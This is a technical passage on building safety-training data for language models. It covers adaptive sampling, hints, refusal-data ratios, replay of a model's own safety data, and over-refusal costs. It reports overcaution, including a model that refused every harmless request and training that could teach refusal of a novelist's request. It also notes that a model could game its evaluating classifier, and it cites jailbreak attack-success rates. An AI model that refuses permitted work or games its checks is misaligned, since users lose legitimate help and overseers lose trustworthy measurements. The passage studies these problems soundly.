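Developers can find different correct answers to hard problems by sampling more where the pass rate is low. Tong and colleagues tested two ways to do this. "Uniform" samples each problem until it has 40 correct answers. "Prop2Diff" collects correct answers in proportion to each problem's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, by Liu and colleagues, samples in stages, which takes less compute. Every problem gets 2 attempts, those still unsolved get 10 more, and any that remain get another 100.

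At a pass rate of 0.01, the first stage, with 2 attempts, yields 0.02 accepted answers on average. The second stage, with 10 attempts, runs only if both of those fail, which has probability 0.99², or about 0.98, so it adds 0.98 × 10 × 0.01, or 0.098. The third stage, with 100 attempts, runs only if all 12 earlier attempts fail, which has probability 0.99¹², or about 0.886, so it adds 0.886 × 100 × 0.01, or 0.886. The total is about 1.0. The table compares this with the other schemes, assuming no limit on attempts for Uniform and Prop2Diff.

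| Scheme | Pass rate 0.5: attempts | Pass rate 0.5: accepted | Pass rate 0.01: attempts | Pass rate 0.01: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts at every prompt | 64 | 32 | 64 | 0.64 |
| Stages of 2, 10 and 100 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Uniform | 80 | 40 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Prop2Diff | 192 | 96 | 19,000 | 190 |

The stages cut the easier prompt's advantage from 50 to 1 to about 2 to 1, but the harder prompt still gets no accepted answer 32 percent of the time. If the harder prompt's pass rate is 0.001, that rises to 89 percent. Uniform removes the imbalance but requires 50 times as much sampling for the harder prompt.

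Tong and colleagues had to limit the attempts per problem. With a limit of 2,048, more than 90 percent of problems reached their quota under Uniform, and the whole dataset took about 5 million samples. At that limit, a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 would yield about 20 correct answers. Their actual experiments drew about 150 million samples, which took 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor.

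Tong and colleagues then trained four models on datasets of equal size, about 590,000 examples each. Compared with ordinary rejection sampling, Prop2Diff raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 39.7 to 46.6 percent and its average over six tests from 35.2 to 39.7. But it lowered all four models' accuracy on grade-school problems by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The average gain was only about one point for the two strongest models, DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the training problems, so new problems would help more than new answers to the same ones.

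The evidence is weaker for the stages that use less compute. When Liu and colleagues added the staged samples to their other training data, accuracy rose from 75.4 to 76.0 percent on one set of competition problems and fell from 16.7 to 13.3 percent on AIME. They did not test the stages against a baseline that gave every problem the same number of attempts, so it is unclear how much the uneven allocation contributed.

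Reinforcement learning can also draw more samples for some prompts than for others. *CERO* (2026) reviews several methods that replace GRPO's fixed group size with one that depends on the prompt. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops when a prompt has a correct answer. If every attempt fails, it replaces one of the failures with a correct answer saved from an earlier training step, so the model can keep learning from rare successes after it stops producing them. *Reinforce-Ada* reports that adaptive sampling raised accuracy by 36.7 points on training prompts that the base model had failed in all 16 tries.

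Methods that choose prompts for efficiency can reduce training on prompts where the desired behavior is rare. *S3AC* (2026) estimates each prompt's difficulty before sampling and favors prompts of medium difficulty. It keeps a minimum chance of selecting very hard prompts, and a request that the assistant refuses only 1 percent of the time would depend on that minimum to be selected.

### Hints

Developers can make success more likely instead of sampling thousands of times. Suppose adding a note that explains what the user is really asking for in the unusual request raises the chance of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.5. Getting four refusals would then take eight samples on average instead of 400. The developers can then remove the note and train the model to give those refusals to the original request.

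Ding and colleagues tried four kinds of help on questions that a model answered correctly less than half the time. They gave it the final answer, a full worked solution, a larger model's comments on its failed attempt, or the first few steps of a solution, with more steps after each failure. The table shows Llama3-8B's accuracy, averaged over three mathematics tests.

| Method | Samples drawn | Questions solved (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
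|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attempts, no help | 240,000 | 68.6 | 36.87 |
| Up to 128 further attempts at hard questions | 1,260,000 | 88.7 | 37.55 |
| Final answer | 310,000 | 98.5 | 38.71 |
| Full solution | 290,000 | 99.8 | 39.14 |
| Comments from a larger model | 310,000 | 97.3 | 39.34 |
| First steps of a solution | 320,000 | 90.2 | 41.64 |

All four kinds of help did better than the extra attempts, using about a quarter of the samples. The full solution let the model solve nearly every question, but the model learned more from the first steps alone and reached higher accuracy. Ding and colleagues found that a model shown a full solution often skipped steps in its own, which may have made those answers worse to learn from. A hint containing only an instruction to refuse could have the same weakness, because the model would not have to work out why the request is dangerous.

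Hints also help with groups in which every rollout fails. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), the average reward on hard mathematics problems rose from 0.091 without help to 0.790 with the longest solution prefix. *POPE* (2026) looks for a short prefix that lets the model succeed at least once, and trains on equal numbers of problems with and without such prefixes. The models gradually learned to solve the problems unaided, including some that ordinary reinforcement learning had not taught them to solve.

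The choice of loss still matters after a hint has led the model to the correct refusal. Without the hint, the refusal's first word is as improbable as before, so DFT would undo much of the benefit of finding it.

### How much safety data, and which examples

Developers can also write the missing prompts and answers themselves, but they then have to decide how many to add. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI studied this question in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), using models up to about the size of GPT-4. They had a language model check each answer against simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains disallowed content", then turned the results into a score and added it to the ordinary reward for helpfulness.

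Their training set had about 5,900 safety-related prompts, half calling for a firm refusal and half for a helpful answer. As the model was trained on a larger share of these prompts, it became safer but refused slightly more harmless requests. Changing the ratio of refusal prompts to helpful ones produced a clearer trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests.

In a smaller group of prompts, users expressed a wish to harm themselves. The right response to these is sympathetic and declines to give methods, but the style of the model's replies was poor at first. Raising the ratio of these prompts to helpful prompts in the data from about 1:4 to about 1:1 improved the style without making the other safety measures worse.

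The choice of examples matters most when there are few of them. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples. Of the four types of example they compared, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, so their method uses only those refusals and draws equally from each category of harm. In the table, a reward model scores harm from 0 to 4, and the attack columns show how often disguised harmful requests got an unsafe answer.

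| Safety examples added | Harm: random choice | Harm: selected refusals | Attacks: random choice (%) | Attacks: selected refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Without any safety examples, the harm score was 2.37. At 150 examples, less than 1 percent of the data, selection lowered the score by a further 0.29, but at 1,000 examples the advantage had nearly disappeared. The attack results suggest that refusals can carry over to disguised requests that are not in the training data, which is encouraging for rare contexts. Balancing the categories does not guarantee this, because an oddly worded request about weapons belongs to the same category as a plainly worded one. The sample could therefore cover every category and still contain only plain wordings.

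### Replaying the model's own safety data

Companies rarely publish the data they used for safety training, so outside developers who fine-tune a model can't mix it back in. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model recreate this data. For each of 38 topics, such as terrorism or privacy violation, they prompt the model to repeat a request that it supposedly refused, and sample 512 times. After removing duplicates and irrelevant requests, they give the model the remaining requests as new prompts and record its answers.

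A separate safety classifier then flags the unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10 percent. Fang and colleagues add the instruction "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." to those requests and replace the unsafe answers with the new ones. Ding and colleagues used a similar kind of hint in mathematics. During fine-tuning on a new task, 10 percent of the examples come from this safety set. Half of those are requests that the model originally answered unsafely, if there are enough.

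The next table shows the percentage of Llama3-8B's answers to harmful requests that the classifier flagged after fine-tuning, averaged over five tasks. Before fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 3.73 percent.

| Safety data mixed in | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28 |
| Model's own answers, unfiltered | 5.91 |
| Filtered requests, unsafe answers removed | 4.99 |
| Filtered requests, unsafe answers replaced by refusals | 0.58 |

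Replaying the model's own answers barely helped. Nearly all the benefit came from supplying refusals for the requests the model had not refused, though the higher share of those requests in the final mix may also have contributed. The results differed for OLMo2, which was already very safe. Its unfiltered answers lowered the rate from 0.95 to 0.55 percent, and the supplied refusals lowered it only slightly further, to 0.50 percent. OLMo2's original public safety data gave a rate of 0.60 percent.

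Replay can also miss unusual requests. The model writes the requests as well as the answers, so the set mostly contains the kinds of request it associates with refusing, and the classifier can correct answers only to requests in the set. If an unusual wording makes up one in 10,000 of the requests that the model generates on a topic, 512 samples have only a 5 percent chance of including it.

Fang and colleagues argue that the generated data are a reliable substitute for the original. They split the KL divergence between the two datasets into a part for the requests and a part for the answers:

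D(original ‖ generated) = D(requests) + average D(answers).

But the divergence can be small even when a context is nearly missing from the generated data. Suppose an unusual kind of request makes up 0.1 percent of the original data and 0.001 percent of the generated data, a hundredth as much. Its term in the divergence is only 0.001 × ln(100), or less than 0.005. Fang and colleagues also measured how similar the requests were on a scale from 0 to 1. Generated requests scored 0.455 against OLMo2's original ones, above the average of 0.293 for public datasets but far from a match.

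Tests on unusual requests are more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics raised Llama3's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests, from 10.5 to 22.9 percent. With the replayed data, the rate fell below 1 percent. The replayed data therefore gave good enough coverage for that test, but developers would need similar tests for each language, format or style of wording that matters to them.

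### What the extra data costs

Adding refusals to the training data can teach a model to refuse too much. Suppose an unusual dangerous request appears 1,000 times in a billion queries, alongside 19,000 harmless questions that resemble it. Training that raises refusals of the dangerous request from 1 to 99 percent prevents 980 harmful answers, but if it also makes the model refuse 10 percent of the harmless questions, it causes 1,900 mistaken refusals. Pham and colleagues report that too many safety examples made their models reject harmless requests.

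Fang and colleagues did not test for this, though their method makes it a concern. One of their examples of an unsafe answer is Llama3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Replacing that answer with a refusal would teach the model to refuse a novelist's request. They also used the same classifier to find unsafe answers and to evaluate the trained models, so a model could score better by learning the classifier's mistakes.

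More replayed data can make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama3 on grade-school mathematics, raising the share of replayed examples from 10 to 30 percent increased its unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 0.86 to 8.07 percent. They suspect the extra examples added noise. They may also have run short of difficult requests and filled more of the mix with easy ones.

Labels can also cause problems. Mixing in a public dataset, BeaverTails, raised Llama3's average rate of unsafe answers from 6.28 to 31.60 percent, even though Fang and colleagues had removed the answers labeled unsafe. At OpenAI, human annotators ranked answers to the safety prompts, and the first model trained on their rankings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The rankings contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and they were enough to cause the problem even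 though they made up only 1 percent of the reward model's data.

Mu and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding bad refusals to the data for harmless requests. In a human evaluation, the corrected model gave no unsafe answers, but it answered only 84.7 percent of harmless requests. With the rule-based score and the same set of prompts, 97.3 percent of answers were safe and the model answered 97.0 percent of harmless requests. The type of answer a prompt called for was not always clear, and human and automatic labels agreed on 85 percent of the prompts that the automatic method marked as harmless and 90 percent of those it marked for firm refusal.

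### Which kinds of rarity data can reach

All of these methods work best when developers know the rare context. Developers need the prompt to use extra attempts or hints, and a list of harm categories won't help them find unfamiliar wordings. For unknown contexts, they have to rely on the model generalizing from the examples they can write.

One-in-a-million failures are even harder to fix, because adding more good answers to ordinary prompts gives training little to correct. Developers could add the failures as answers to avoid, but they would first have to find them, perhaps with a model trained to search for harmful outputs.

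| Change to the data | Rare context | Rare response | Tail failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts at hard prompts | Only if the prompt is in the set | Yes, if the pass rate is high enough for the budget | No, because the check discards failures |
| Hints | Only if the prompt is in the set | Yes, even if the model almost never gives it unaided | Not directly |
| Written or selected safety examples | Yes, if developers know the context; otherwise through generalization | Yes, if the loss doesn't shrink its gradient | Only through generalization |
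| Replay of the model's own data | Only if the model generates such requests | Only after someone corrects the answers | Only through generalization |
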